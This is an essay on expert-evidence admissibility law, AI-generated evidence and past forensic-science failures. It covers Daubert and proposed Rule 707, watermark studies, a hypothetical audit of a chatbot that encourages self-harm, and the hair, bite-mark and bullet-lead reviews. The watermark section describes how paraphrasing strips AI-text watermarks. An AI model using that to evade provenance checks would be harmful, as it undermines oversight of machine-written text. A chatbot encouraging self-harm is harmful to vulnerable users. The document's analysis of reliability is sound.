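Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with malformed limbs. Their mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and the families sued its maker, Merrell Dow. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the patient data. The lower courts excluded their testimony because scientists did not generally accept such evidence as proof of harm when so many studies of patients had found no such harm.

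In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, had replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Under Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, the judge has to decide whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and whether it fits the facts of the case. The justices suggested five questions:

- Can the technique be tested, and has anyone tested it?
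- Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do any standards control how people carry it out?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

The Supreme Court did not intend the five Daubert factors as a checklist, and a method can be admissible without satisfying all of them. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists".

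The families won the argument about Frye but lost the case. The Supreme Court sent it back to the appeals court, which applied the new test itself in 1995 and excluded the experts again. The judges noted that none of the experts had studied Bendectin before the litigation or published their work on it in a scientific journal. They also found that the statistical evidence, even if admitted, would not have shown that the drug more than doubled the risk of a birth defect.

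Doubling matters because the families had to prove that Bendectin was more likely than not the cause. Suppose 10 in 10,000 babies have a certain defect when the mother doesn't take a drug, and 15 in 10,000 have it when she does. The drug then accounts for five of the 15 cases, so the chance that it caused any one of them is only about one in three. That chance passes one half only when the rate passes 20 in 10,000. An expert can therefore have good evidence that a product is harmful and still be unable to say that it probably harmed the plaintiff.

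### Joiner, Kumho Tire and the 2023 amendment

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned an electrician with lung cancer who blamed chemicals in the fluid that cooled transformers. His experts relied partly on a study of infant mice injected with huge doses. The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony, and the Supreme Court agreed that the gap between the data and their opinion was too wide. Before this decision, an expert could argue that judges should examine only methods, not conclusions. Under *Joiner*, appeal courts can overturn a ruling on whether to admit expert evidence only if the trial judge abused their discretion. As a result, two judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same method, and both rulings can survive an appeal.

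In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an engineer wanted to testify that a defect had made a tyre fail. He looked for four signs that the owner had misused the tyre, and if he found fewer than two, he blamed a defect. The engineer's side argued that Daubert covered only scientists. The Supreme Court held that it covers every kind of expert, although the judge may choose which of the five questions to ask. The expert must be as rigorous in court as in ordinary professional work. The Court also said that general acceptance within a discipline doesn't help show that testimony is reliable if the discipline itself is unreliable, such as astrology. An AI auditor trained as an accountant therefore can't avoid the test by saying they aren't a scientist.

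The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 mostly clarified what the rule already required. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the rules, explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight. A judge who doubted that an expert had enough data would let the expert testify and leave the jury to judge whether the data was sufficient. The rule now states that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. It also requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method. In the official note, the committee warns forensic experts who rely on subjective methods against claiming absolute certainty.

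### Which rule applies where

All federal courts follow Rule 702 and Daubert, and most states have adopted the same or a similar approach. The District of Columbia, where Frye began, abandoned it in 2016. Illinois, New York, Pennsylvania, Washington and Minnesota still use versions of Frye for novel scientific methods. California applies its similar Kelly rule to new scientific techniques, and its judges must also exclude speculative expert opinions.

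Illinois, New York and California also have the most developed state laws on frontier AI. If the Illinois attorney general sued a developer in state court over a false safety statement, the dispute about an AI evaluator's methods might therefore depend on whether the field generally accepts them, and thus on who counts as part of the field.

England and Wales have no direct equivalent of Daubert. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed a reliability test for expert evidence in criminal trials, but the government declined to legislate because of the cost. The courts changed their procedures instead. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) summarises Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules as requiring expert evidence to be objective, unbiased and sufficiently reliable. Guidance for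 judges lists factors they may consider, including the quality of the expert's data and the margin of uncertainty. The expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to whoever is paying the expert.

### How judges apply the tests

The usefulness of the five Daubert questions depends on how well judges understand them. For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges. Nearly all approved of their role in screening experts, but only about one in 20 clearly understood what it means for a theory to be testable, or what an error rate is. The survey is old, and judges have had more training since then, but it covered the two questions that matter most for an untried method.

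The choice between Frye and Daubert may matter less than lawyers suppose. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon tested this indirectly in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005). They reasoned that if Daubert were stricter, companies sued in Frye states would move their cases to federal court more often. They found no significant difference, but companies have many other reasons for choosing a court, so they could have missed a small effect. In criminal cases, Jennifer Groscup and colleagues (2002) compared appeal decisions from before and after Daubert and found that courts admitted experts at about the same rate.

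The difference between civil and criminal cases is more worrying. D. Michael Risinger's *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000) reviewed several years of decisions and found that civil defendants, often companies, won most of their challenges to the reliability of plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to the government's experts. This looks backwards, since a criminal defendant may lose their freedom and a company usually risks only money.

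Part of the difference may be legitimate, because prosecutors often rely on routine chemical tests that deserve to be admitted, while plaintiffs sometimes rely on theories that an expert developed for the lawsuit. Risinger could also count only the challenges that led to a reported decision. But a company can pay scientists to find weaknesses in an opposing expert's work, and most criminal defendants can't. Judges are also reluctant to exclude a method that their own court has accepted for decades.

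Criminal defendants do sometimes win. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 that a firearms examiner should not have told the jury, without qualification, that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The examiner could have said only that the marks on the bullets were consistent with the gun. The majority closely examined the error-rate studies, including the dispute over inconclusive answers. The ruling depended on those studies and came 30 years after *Daubert*.

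Defenders of a more permissive approach reply that judges were never supposed to exclude every weak expert. The Supreme Court wrote in Daubert that the traditional ways to challenge "shaky but admissible evidence" are cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful instructions to the jury. This argument has some merit, because excluding an expert may end a lawsuit before a jury hears it, and some unpopular theories turn out to be right.

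The remedy works only if the other side has an expert, and even then it may not work well. In a 2008 experiment by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera, mock jurors who heard an opposing expert became more sceptical of the first expert whether or not the first expert's study was flawed, so the opposing testimony did not help them recognise a bad study. Cross-examination is better at exposing a false credential or a changed story than at exposing a flaw in a method the witness sincerely believes in.

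### When an AI system's output is the evidence

AI can come before a judge in two ways. A party may offer an AI system's output as evidence, such as a face-recognition match. Or an expert who has tested an AI system may want to tell the jury how it behaves, as an AI auditor would. Most of the recent work on new rules concerns outputs.

Courts have already admitted the results of complex software, with uneven scrutiny. Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* describes a 2021 decision in which a federal appeals court allowed evidence from STRmix, a program that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA, without requiring separate error rates for simple and complex mixtures. Courts in California and Pennsylvania refused to order the makers of similar programs to disclose their source code, but a New Jersey court required disclosure in 2021, under a confidentiality order. Some courts have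 treated a face-recognition match as only a lead that a detective then "confirmed", so nobody had to show that the system was reliable. Afroze objects that having already seen the match was likely to influence the detective.

If a testifying expert relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 requires the expert to show that the tool is reliable. This leaves a gap when no expert testifies. A police officer, for example, might run a face-recognition search and report the result without knowing how the system works. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a victim from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

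Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to the output itself. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department opposed. The public could comment from August 2025 until February 2026. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

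The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases, while others saw no problem yet and preferred to wait. Most commentators found the phrase "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the draft would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. This is plausible, since a party might read a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert as permission not to call one.

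In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, but it revised the draft and kept it for further study. The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to notify the other side.

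Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule was more than three years away at the earliest, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

Bellin would extend the ban on hearsay instead. Witnesses generally may not repeat what another person told them outside court, and he would treat what an AI "told" them the same way, with exceptions for evidence that should be heard. The committee thinks hearsay rules are a poor fit because their remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's rule would exclude the victim's story about ChatGPT, but it is less clear how it would help a judge decide whether a face-recognition system is accurate enough.

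The revised draft's explanatory note may be more useful than the rule. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether critics can access it, for instance through research licences. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the judge should usually exclude that result unless validation studies show a low error rate. PCAST took much the same view of fingerprint examiners, whose reasoning is also hard to inspect. Judges can already ask these questions under Rule 702, and a vendor that expected them would have a reason to hire independent evaluators.

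### AI watermarks as evidence

Watermarks are a good example of AI evidence that might reach court before anyone has established its error rate. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI model adds as it writes. In one common method, called KGW, software uses each word to sort the possible next words into "green" and "red" lists and makes the model more likely to choose a green one. A detector then counts the green words, which should make up a larger share of watermarked text than of ordinary writing.

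In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three watermarking methods, including an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text. They generated 30 watermarked texts with each method and checked whether the detector found the watermark. Then they had an AI model paraphrase the texts, kept only the paraphrases that stayed close in meaning, and tested again. They also ran the detectors on paraphrased human writing that had no watermark.

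| Method | Watermarked texts missed | Detections lost after paraphrasing | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 21 of 30 (70%) | 100 of 100 | 0 of 237 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30 (83%) | 41 of 41 | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text (open-source version) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 58 of 59 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

Tamim and Khan conclude that all three methods satisfy the Daubert factors on testing and peer review but fail those on error rates and standards. They argue that the measured error rates depend so heavily on the attack and the configuration that no expert could apply them to a particular case.

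Some of the figures look worse than they should because the texts were only 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If half the vocabulary is green, 50 tokens of ordinary text contain 25 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The KGW detector flags a text only if its count is at least four standard deviations above average, which means 40 green tokens, or 80%. In a text of 500 tokens, 59% would be enough. Many of the watermarks were probably missed because the texts were too short, and Tamim and Khan agree that someone should test longer ones. The 100 lost detections are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are all paraphrases of the same nine texts, the only ones in which the KGW detector had found the mark before paraphrasing.

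The main conclusion still holds, and an earlier study that Tamim and Khan cite supports it better than their own figures do. In that study, the SynthID detector caught 99.8% of unaltered texts and 49.8% of moderately paraphrased ones. Tamim and Khan's configuration caught 20% of unaltered texts. An expert who quoted any of these figures in court would have to show that the disputed text was similar in length, model and editing to the texts in that experiment.

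The paper opens with a prosecutor who presents a positive watermark result, and the defence then paraphrases the text until the mark disappears. Tamim and Khan write that the evidence has "evaporated", but it still stands, because removing a mark from a copy does not explain how the mark got into the original. For a positive result, the judge should ask how often the detector flags unmarked text, and two of the three methods never did so in 237 attempts. The missed watermarks matter for a negative result, which on these figures is very weak evidence that a human wrote the text.

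Judges may hear such arguments in disputes over deepfakes, which are convincing AI fabrications of images, video or sound. The committee has a working draft of another rule, 901(c), to cover them. A party who calls an item fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI lawyer Shira Anderson told the committee in October that watermarking systems would improve but never become completely reliable. The need for a rule looks modest so far. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January 2026, only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake, though this count excludes fakes that nobody challenged.

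### When the expert has tested an AI system

Few rulings from 2025 or 2026 concern experts who tested an AI system and wanted to report what they found. The better-known recent cases are about experts who used AI carelessly. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* reports that a federal judge disposed of a nurse's claim against a supplement maker after finding that a key expert had destroyed his credibility with false citations from a chatbot. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* covers another case, in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report. Experts can learn from these rulings to check their references, but not whether 1,000 test conversations are enough to describe a chatbot's behaviour.

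In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) proposed a discipline for investigating AI failures to a standard that courts would accept, and complained that specialists in digital forensics and AI safety were not working together. Rulings are lacking partly because cases can end before a judge has to examine the science. In January 2026, for example, the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits brought by families who blamed its product for harm to their children, including suicides.

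A hypothetical case shows what a judge might ask. Parents sue a chatbot company after their son's death, and their expert plans to testify that the chatbot "encourages self-harm 4% of the time". To get that figure, she wrote 50 scenarios in which a distressed user asks for help and ran each one 20 times. An AI grader flagged 40 of the 1,000 replies as encouraging self-harm.

Her claim is testable, because the company can run the same scenarios and see whether it gets the same result. That requires the same version of the chatbot, with the same settings and hidden instructions. If the company has retired that version, nobody can repeat her work. Testing her method is a separate task, which she could do by applying it to chatbots that researchers had altered to encourage self-harm at known rates and comparing her results with those rates.

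Peer review would help the expert somewhat if a journal had published her scenarios and scoring rules. The reviewers would have examined her general approach, but probably not the 1,000 replies in this case. The judge should also ask whether she designed the study before the parents' lawyers hired her, as the appeal court did with the Bendectin experts.

Her testimony is most vulnerable on the error rate. Suppose people check the grader and find that it catches 90% of harmful replies but also flags 3% of harmless ones. If about 11 in 1,000 replies were harmful, the grader would flag about ten of them and about 30 harmless ones, which would produce her 4% result even though the true rate was close to 1%.

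Now suppose the parents' lawyers have psychiatrists read the 40 flagged replies, and the psychiatrists agree that every one is harmful. All 40 could still have come from just two scenarios that produced a harmful reply every time, which would mean she had found two failures in 50 scenarios, not 40 in 1,000. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.5% to 14%, and they are not a random sample because she wrote them herself.

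She has no standard to follow like the toxicologists' Standard 036, only voluntary guidance from NIST. She can partly make up for this by showing that she fixed her scenarios and scoring rules in advance and reported every run. If she had tried 500 scenarios and kept only the 50 with the worst replies, the 4% would be meaningless.

General acceptance again depends on the choice of field. AI evaluators commonly run prompts repeatedly and use AI graders, so they would probably accept her approach. Psychiatrists might object to her definition of encouragement, and statisticians to her scenarios. In a Frye state, the judge might avoid the question by deciding that asking a chatbot questions and counting the answers is not a novel scientific method. That would be a mistake, because the difficult part is using the count to estimate a rate for real users.

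A careful judge would probably let her testify to less than she wanted. She could tell the jury that two of her 50 scenarios repeatedly drew replies encouraging self-harm, and show them the replies. This might be powerful evidence that the company could have found the problem with ordinary testing. She should not say that the chatbot encourages self-harm 4% of the time, because her data do not describe ordinary use. She would have even less basis for saying that it caused the son's death. The parents would need his own conversations and an expert on suicide to support that claim.

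### Audits that never reach a judge

Courts will never ask these questions about most AI audits, because nobody will offer the audits as evidence. Audits under the White House accord are for companies and their boards, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and many lawsuits settle. Even at trial, a judge usually examines an expert's method only if the other side objects.

A ruling also has limited effect outside the case. An auditor whose testimony is excluded can deliver a report based on the same method to another client the next day. Admission means only that the judge found the method good enough for a jury to hear about in that case, but the auditor may well advertise it as a judicial endorsement.

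A company's directors could put Daubert's five questions to their auditor without waiting for a lawsuit, and a regulator could require written answers. But neither would have an opposing side to challenge the auditor. In the imagined case, the opposing side would have looked for the grader's false alarms and noticed that all 40 bad replies came from two scenarios. Without a lawsuit, someone would have to pay a second expert to do that work and give that expert the transcripts.

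## How unproven forensic methods were accepted and later exposed

A flaw in an expert's method can go unnoticed at trial even though there is an opposing side. Courts relied on each of the following five kinds of evidence for more than ten years before outsiders showed what was wrong with it.

### Microscopic hair comparison

FBI examiners used linked microscopes to compare the colour, thickness and pigment of a hair from a crime scene with one from a suspect. This could often rule a person out, since a straight blond hair is unlikely to come from someone with curly black hair. But when the hairs looked alike, examiners overstated what this showed, in three ways described by Wisconsin Watch (2017). Some implied that the hair could have come from nobody else, and some gave odds that they had no data to calculate. Others cited the number of hairs they had compared in their careers as if it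 made a match more certain.

Jurors trusted the FBI, and a second opinion from a state or local analyst was not always independent. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases* (2015), the bureau's examiners had trained 500 to 1,000 of them, who may well have learned the same mistakes.

Nobody had established how often hairs from different people look alike, as the ABA Journal's *Flawed FBI hair testimony was widespread in criminal cases before 2000, initial* notes. In 2002 Max Houck and Bruce Budowle, who had both worked at the FBI Laboratory, reported DNA tests on 80 hairs that examiners had associated with a particular person. Nine of the hairs (11%) came from someone else.

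DNA tests eventually exposed the problem in court cases too. At Santae Tribble's murder trial in Washington, D.C., in 1980, the prosecutor suggested that there was one chance in ten million that a hair found near the scene belonged to someone other than Tribble. He spent more than two decades in prison. In 2012, DNA tests showed that none of the 13 hairs in the case was his and that one had come from a dog. His exoneration was one of three that led the FBI and the Justice Department to review old cases.

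The reviewers identified nearly 3,000 cases and had reviewed about 500 when they published their first results in April 2015. In 268 of these, an examiner had given trial testimony that helped the prosecution. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair* reports that this testimony contained erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 cases, or 96%. There were errors in 33 of the 35 cases that had ended in a death sentence, and nine of those defendants had already been executed.

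The 96% is the share of these trials in which an examiner made a claim that the science could not support. People often mistake it for the method's error rate, but in many of those trials the hair may still have been the defendant's.

The Justice Department agreed not to object when federal prisoners appealed after the deadline, but it could not make the same promise for state courts. It also offered DNA tests where hairs survived. Missing transcripts slowed the review, according to NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, an account by the defence lawyers' association that took part.

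### Bite marks

Dentists can reliably identify a body by comparing its full set of teeth with dental records. From the 1970s, some also claimed they could identify a biter from the bruise a bite leaves. For this to work, front teeth must differ enough to tell people apart, skin must record the differences accurately, and an examiner must be able to read them.

Bite-mark comparison looked easy to follow, and in *People v. Marx* (1975) a California appeals court allowed it partly because jurors could look at the photographs and dental casts themselves. In 1984 the dentist Raymond Rawson and colleagues calculated from 397 bites in wax that the teeth of the lower jaw could take about six trillion combinations of positions. They had not checked whether one tooth's position depends on the positions of its neighbours, as it presumably does in a crowded mouth. Other researchers repeated the analysis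 in 2011 with 344 dental casts and found similar teeth more often than Rawson had.

*Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a review for NIST, found that the data did not support any of the three premises. A particular problem was that skin distorts the marks. In one experiment, researchers pressed a dental stamp into the shoulders of 40 volunteers, and the apparent width of a tooth changed by up to 54% depending on how the volunteers held their arms. In another, 39 examiners looked at photographs from 100 cases and answered three basic questions, including whether the injury was a human bite. They reached 90% agreement across the three questions in only eight cases. NIST later finalised the review with minor changes.

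Warnings had come much earlier. In 1960 the British dentist Ron Fearnhead found that a model of an uninvolved person's teeth fitted a bite mark in food just as well as a model of the biter's teeth did. He concluded that courts should never admit identifications based on bite bruises in flesh.

Courts noticed such errors only after DNA testing revealed them. Rawson testified that Ray Krone's teeth had made the marks on a murdered woman in Arizona, and Krone went to death row in 1992. Ten years later, DNA cleared him and pointed to another man. In 2013, the Associated Press counted at least 24 men who had been convicted or charged partly on bite-mark evidence and were later exonerated.

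The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies forensic dentists, no longer lets its members claim that a bite mark matches a person's teeth. They may say only that they exclude the person, do not exclude them, or cannot tell. Even excluding someone goes beyond the evidence, because the skin distortion that can implicate an innocent person can also make the real biter's teeth appear not to fit.

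### Bullet lead

When a bullet was too damaged to match to a gun, the FBI could measure seven elements in its lead, including antimony and copper. If the amounts matched those in a suspect's unused cartridges, examiners testified that the bullets probably came from the same source, and sometimes from the same box.

The measurements used in bullet lead analysis were good. *National Academy of Sciences Releases FBI-Commissioned Study on Bullet Lead Analysis*, an FBI press release, cites about 50 publications in support of the method. But juries also needed to know how many other bullets would match, and the FBI had no reliable answer.

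The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) found that one uniform batch of lead could produce from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, enough to fill 240 to 700,000 boxes of 50. A single box could contain bullets of up to 14 different compositions. Nobody had data on where manufacturers' batches went, so an examiner could not tell how many gun owners in a town had matching bullets.

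William Tobin, a retired FBI metallurgist, and other metallurgists studied how smelters made bullet lead and challenged the FBI's tests of it. *Shooting Holes in Bullet Analysis* (Gallagher, 2005) also credits Jacqueline Behn, a New Jersey woman who was trying to clear her brother of murder. An appeals court reversed his conviction in 2005, and *FBI bullet test misses target* (Post, 2005) suggested that hundreds of other cases could follow. The FBI had suspended the tests in 2004 and abandoned them in September 2005.

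The FBI counted about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s in which it had done compositional bullet lead analysis, and fewer than 500 in which it had presented the results at trial. *Results of the FBI Laboratory's Evaluation of Compositional Bullet Lead Analysis Testimonies* (LeBeau, 2013) reports that the FBI later evaluated 232 transcripts and judged the testimony inappropriate in 150, or 65%. Some examiners had linked a bullet to a single box of ammunition, and others had not mentioned how many unrelated bullets would match.

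### Hair drug tests at a Toronto hospital

The Motherisk laboratory at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children tested hair for drugs and alcohol, mostly to tell child protection agencies whether a parent was using them. Beaman (2018), in *Harmful Impacts*, counts more than 24,000 samples from over 16,000 people between 2005 and 2015.

The hospital's name made the results persuasive, and the laboratory seemed to do well in proficiency tests, which SickKids took as assurance that its testing was reliable. But SickKids admitted in its *Updated Motherisk Program Summary of Findings to Date* (2015) that for several years the proficiency-test results submitted as Motherisk's had come from another laboratory.

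The Motherisk laboratory often relied on an antibody screen without the confirming test that toxicologists require. According to VICE News, it reported possible positives to child protection agencies as definite ones. Technicians also did not routinely wash hair samples, so smoke in a room could make a parent look like a drug user. The staff had no formal forensic training, and the laboratory had no standard operating procedures until 2011.

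Tamara Broomfield's case exposed the faults in Motherisk's testing. In 2009 a judge relied on evidence from Motherisk staff to convict her of giving her young son cocaine over 14 months. On appeal, her lawyers brought in Craig Chatterton, an Alberta toxicologist, who criticised the laboratory's methods. The court quashed her two cocaine convictions. Ontario then appointed a retired judge, Susan Lang, to review the testing, and she found it inadequate and unreliable. *The Motherisk Independent Review*, an official summary, adds that courts had generally not given the results the scrutiny that expert evidence requires. The Toronto Star later found that many of the same faults had come up in a Colorado case more than two decades before Lang's report.

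A commission under another judge, Judith Beaman, reviewed 1,291 cases. rdnewsNOW reported that the tests had significantly affected the outcome in 56 of them, or about 4%. Seven families had obtained legal remedies, and children had returned home in four cases. A court might decide that moving a settled child again would do more harm. Beaman also thought the testing had harmed parents whose cases would have ended the same way without it, because many had agreed to it for fear of losing their children.

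### Charles Smith's autopsies

Charles Smith, a pathologist at the same hospital, claimed he could tell from a child's body whether someone had killed the child. He performed over 1,000 autopsies on children and testified with great confidence. In his *Commissioner's Statement on Release of the Report* (2008) for the Inquiry into Pediatric Forensic Pathology in Ontario, Justice Stephen Goudge said that Smith became a leading expert largely because nobody in the province had the training to challenge him. Smith called his own forensic training "woefully inadequate".

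No one regularly checked Smith's conclusions. Prosecutors charged a 12-year-old girl with manslaughter after he concluded that a baby in her care had died of shaking. A judge in Timmins, Ontario, acquitted her in 1991 and criticised Smith's work in detail, but his superiors let him carry on for another decade.

In 2005 a new chief coroner ordered a review of 45 deaths that Smith had considered homicides or suspicious. *From Schadenfreude to Contemplation (2012)* reports that the reviewers questioned his conclusions in 20 of them, 13 of which had led to convictions. William Mullins-Johnson had spent 12 years in prison for murdering his niece, but other experts concluded that she had died naturally. In another case, described by CTV News, Smith said a mother had stabbed her daughter 80 times with scissors. Other pathologists concluded that a dog had mauled the girl.

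Goudge found that Smith had misled courts about his expertise and had believed his job was to help the prosecution. Goudge made 169 recommendations, including proper training and certification in forensic pathology, which Canada lacked, and a council to oversee the coroner's office. Smith's regulator found him incompetent in 2011, twenty years after the Timmins acquittal.

### Missing safeguards

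The five failures had different causes, and each happened despite something that might have reassured an outsider.

| Episode | Main safeguard missing | What was in order |
|---|---|---|
| Hair comparison | Validation and a limit on wording in court | Training by the FBI |
| Bite marks | Validation | Certification by a specialist board |
| Bullet lead | Validation of the inference and a limit on wording | Excellent instruments; from 1998, an accredited laboratory |
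| Motherisk | Forensic training, accreditation and a confirming test | A respected hospital and good proficiency scores |
| Charles Smith | Training and outside review | A medical licence and a senior post |

Credentials would probably have helped most in Ontario, where an accreditor could have asked Motherisk about its confirming tests and a forensic board could have rejected Smith. Credentials did little against bite-mark analysis because the board's examiners also believed in the method. The FBI's hair reports often included a warning that a hair could not positively identify anyone, but no one regularly compared the reports with examiners' testimony.

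Practitioners object that critics confuse bad testimony with a bad method. LeBeau writes that the FBI stood by its bullet-lead reports and the method's foundation, and he lists the media's "junk science" label among the reasons the FBI gave up the method. The National Research Council partly agreed, because bullets from the same batch are more likely to match than bullets from different batches. The law professor David Kaye argued in 2015 that commentators went too far when they concluded from the hair review that the FBI had faked an entire field.

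This is a fair defence of bullet-lead and hair comparison as weak evidence, but not of bite marks. Practitioners also complain, rightly, that exonerations are a biased sample, because nobody counts the cases in which a method pointed to the right person. The remedy is to test examiners on cases with known answers, which practitioners could have done decades ago.

### The 2009 report and what came of it

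Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the whole field, and the Academy's committee published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* in 2009. A federal judge and a statistician led the committee, which included several forensic practitioners. The committee concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. It made 13 recommendations, and most of the important ones are still unfulfilled or only partly fulfilled.

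| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| An independent federal institute of forensic science | Congress never created it |
| Compulsory accreditation and certification | No national requirement; Texas and some other states have their own rules |
| Research on accuracy and bias | Partly done, including the FBI's studies of fingerprint and firearms examiners |
| Standard wording for reports and testimony | The Justice Department adopted rules for its own examiners |
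| Laboratories outside police and prosecutors' control | Rare |
| Medical examiners in place of coroners | Many states still have coroners |

The federal institute mattered most because it was supposed to drive the other reforms. The Justice Department and NIST set up the National Commission on Forensic Science in 2013 as a partial substitute. It could only advise, but it brought independent scientists, judges and defence lawyers together with practitioners. In 2016 it persuaded the department to stop its experts from claiming "reasonable scientific certainty", a phrase with no scientific meaning.

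Attorney General Jeff Sessions let the commission's charter lapse in April 2017 and moved its work to a group inside the department. This put the department, which employs federal prosecutors, in charge of reforming the evidence those prosecutors use.

NIST has continued two parts of the work. It reviews the scientific foundations of forensic methods, which Congress began funding in fiscal year 2018, and started with DNA mixtures, bite marks, digital evidence and firearms. It also runs OSAC, whose registry had more than 200 standards by 2025, including the toxicologists' Standard 036. Laboratories follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or an accreditor requires them. Some of the standards may also be too weak. In *Vacuous standards* (2020), Geoffrey Morrison and colleagues complained that a laboratory could meet certain standards without showing that its results were valid.

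### Two ways Texas corrects old errors

Texas created its Forensic Science Commission in 2005, after scandals at Houston's police laboratory. The commission licenses analysts, investigates complaints about forensic work, and publishes its findings, but it cannot overturn a conviction.

The Texas Forensic Science Commission investigated the case of Cameron Todd Willingham early in its history. Texas had executed Willingham in 2004 after convicting him of setting a fire that killed his three daughters. The commission hired a fire scientist, Craig Beyler, who reported in 2009 that the investigators had no scientific basis for calling the fire arson. Days before Beyler was due to testify, Governor Rick Perry, who had let the execution go ahead, replaced the chairman and other members, and the new chairman cancelled the hearing. In 2011 the state's attorney general advised that the commission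 had no authority over evidence that predated it. The commission still recommended better training for fire investigators and a review of old arson cases, and legislators later widened its powers.

The commission's bite-mark investigation went better. It began with a complaint on behalf of Steven Chaney, whom a jury had convicted of murder after a dentist testified that the odds of someone else having made the bite mark were one in a million. In 2016 the commission recommended that Texas courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until, among other conditions, researchers had shown that examiners could reliably recognise a human bite. It also looked for other convictions that had relied on such comparisons.

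Chaney won his freedom through a separate law, Article 11.073 of the Texas Code of Criminal Procedure. Courts usually won't reopen a conviction just because an expert has changed their mind, since otherwise few cases would ever end. But since 2013, Article 11.073 has allowed prisoners to get a conviction overturned with scientific evidence that was not available at trial. The prisoner must show that the jury would more likely than not have acquitted if it had seen the new evidence. Texas's highest criminal court declared Chaney innocent in 2018.

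The law has helped fewer people than its supporters hoped. The Texas Defender Service, which represents prisoners, counted 74 applications decided in the law's first decade. About a third came from people facing execution, and all of those failed. But in October 2025 the court halted the execution of Robert Roberson, who was convicted of shaking his daughter to death, and sent his case back for reconsideration under the law.

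The two mechanisms work best together. An investigation can find many cases with the same flaw, but prisoners can benefit from its findings only through the law. AI auditing has no equivalent of either, though an incident board with access to old audits could investigate.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Software said to recognise AI-written text has already gone through much of this cycle. It looks for patterns typical of AI writing, whereas the watermark detectors that courts may have to consider look for a hidden mark. Teachers began to rely on this software soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because they needed quick answers and it gave a precise-looking percentage.

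Vendors had often not tested their detectors on writing by the people who would face accusations. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, probably because they treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI. They did well on essays by American schoolchildren. OpenAI withdrew its own detector that July, after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

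In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission acted against one vendor, Workado, which had advertised its detector as 98% accurate. The commission said that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance, and that Workado had trained the underlying model only on academic writing. It ordered the company to keep evidence for any future claims and to email customers about the settlement.

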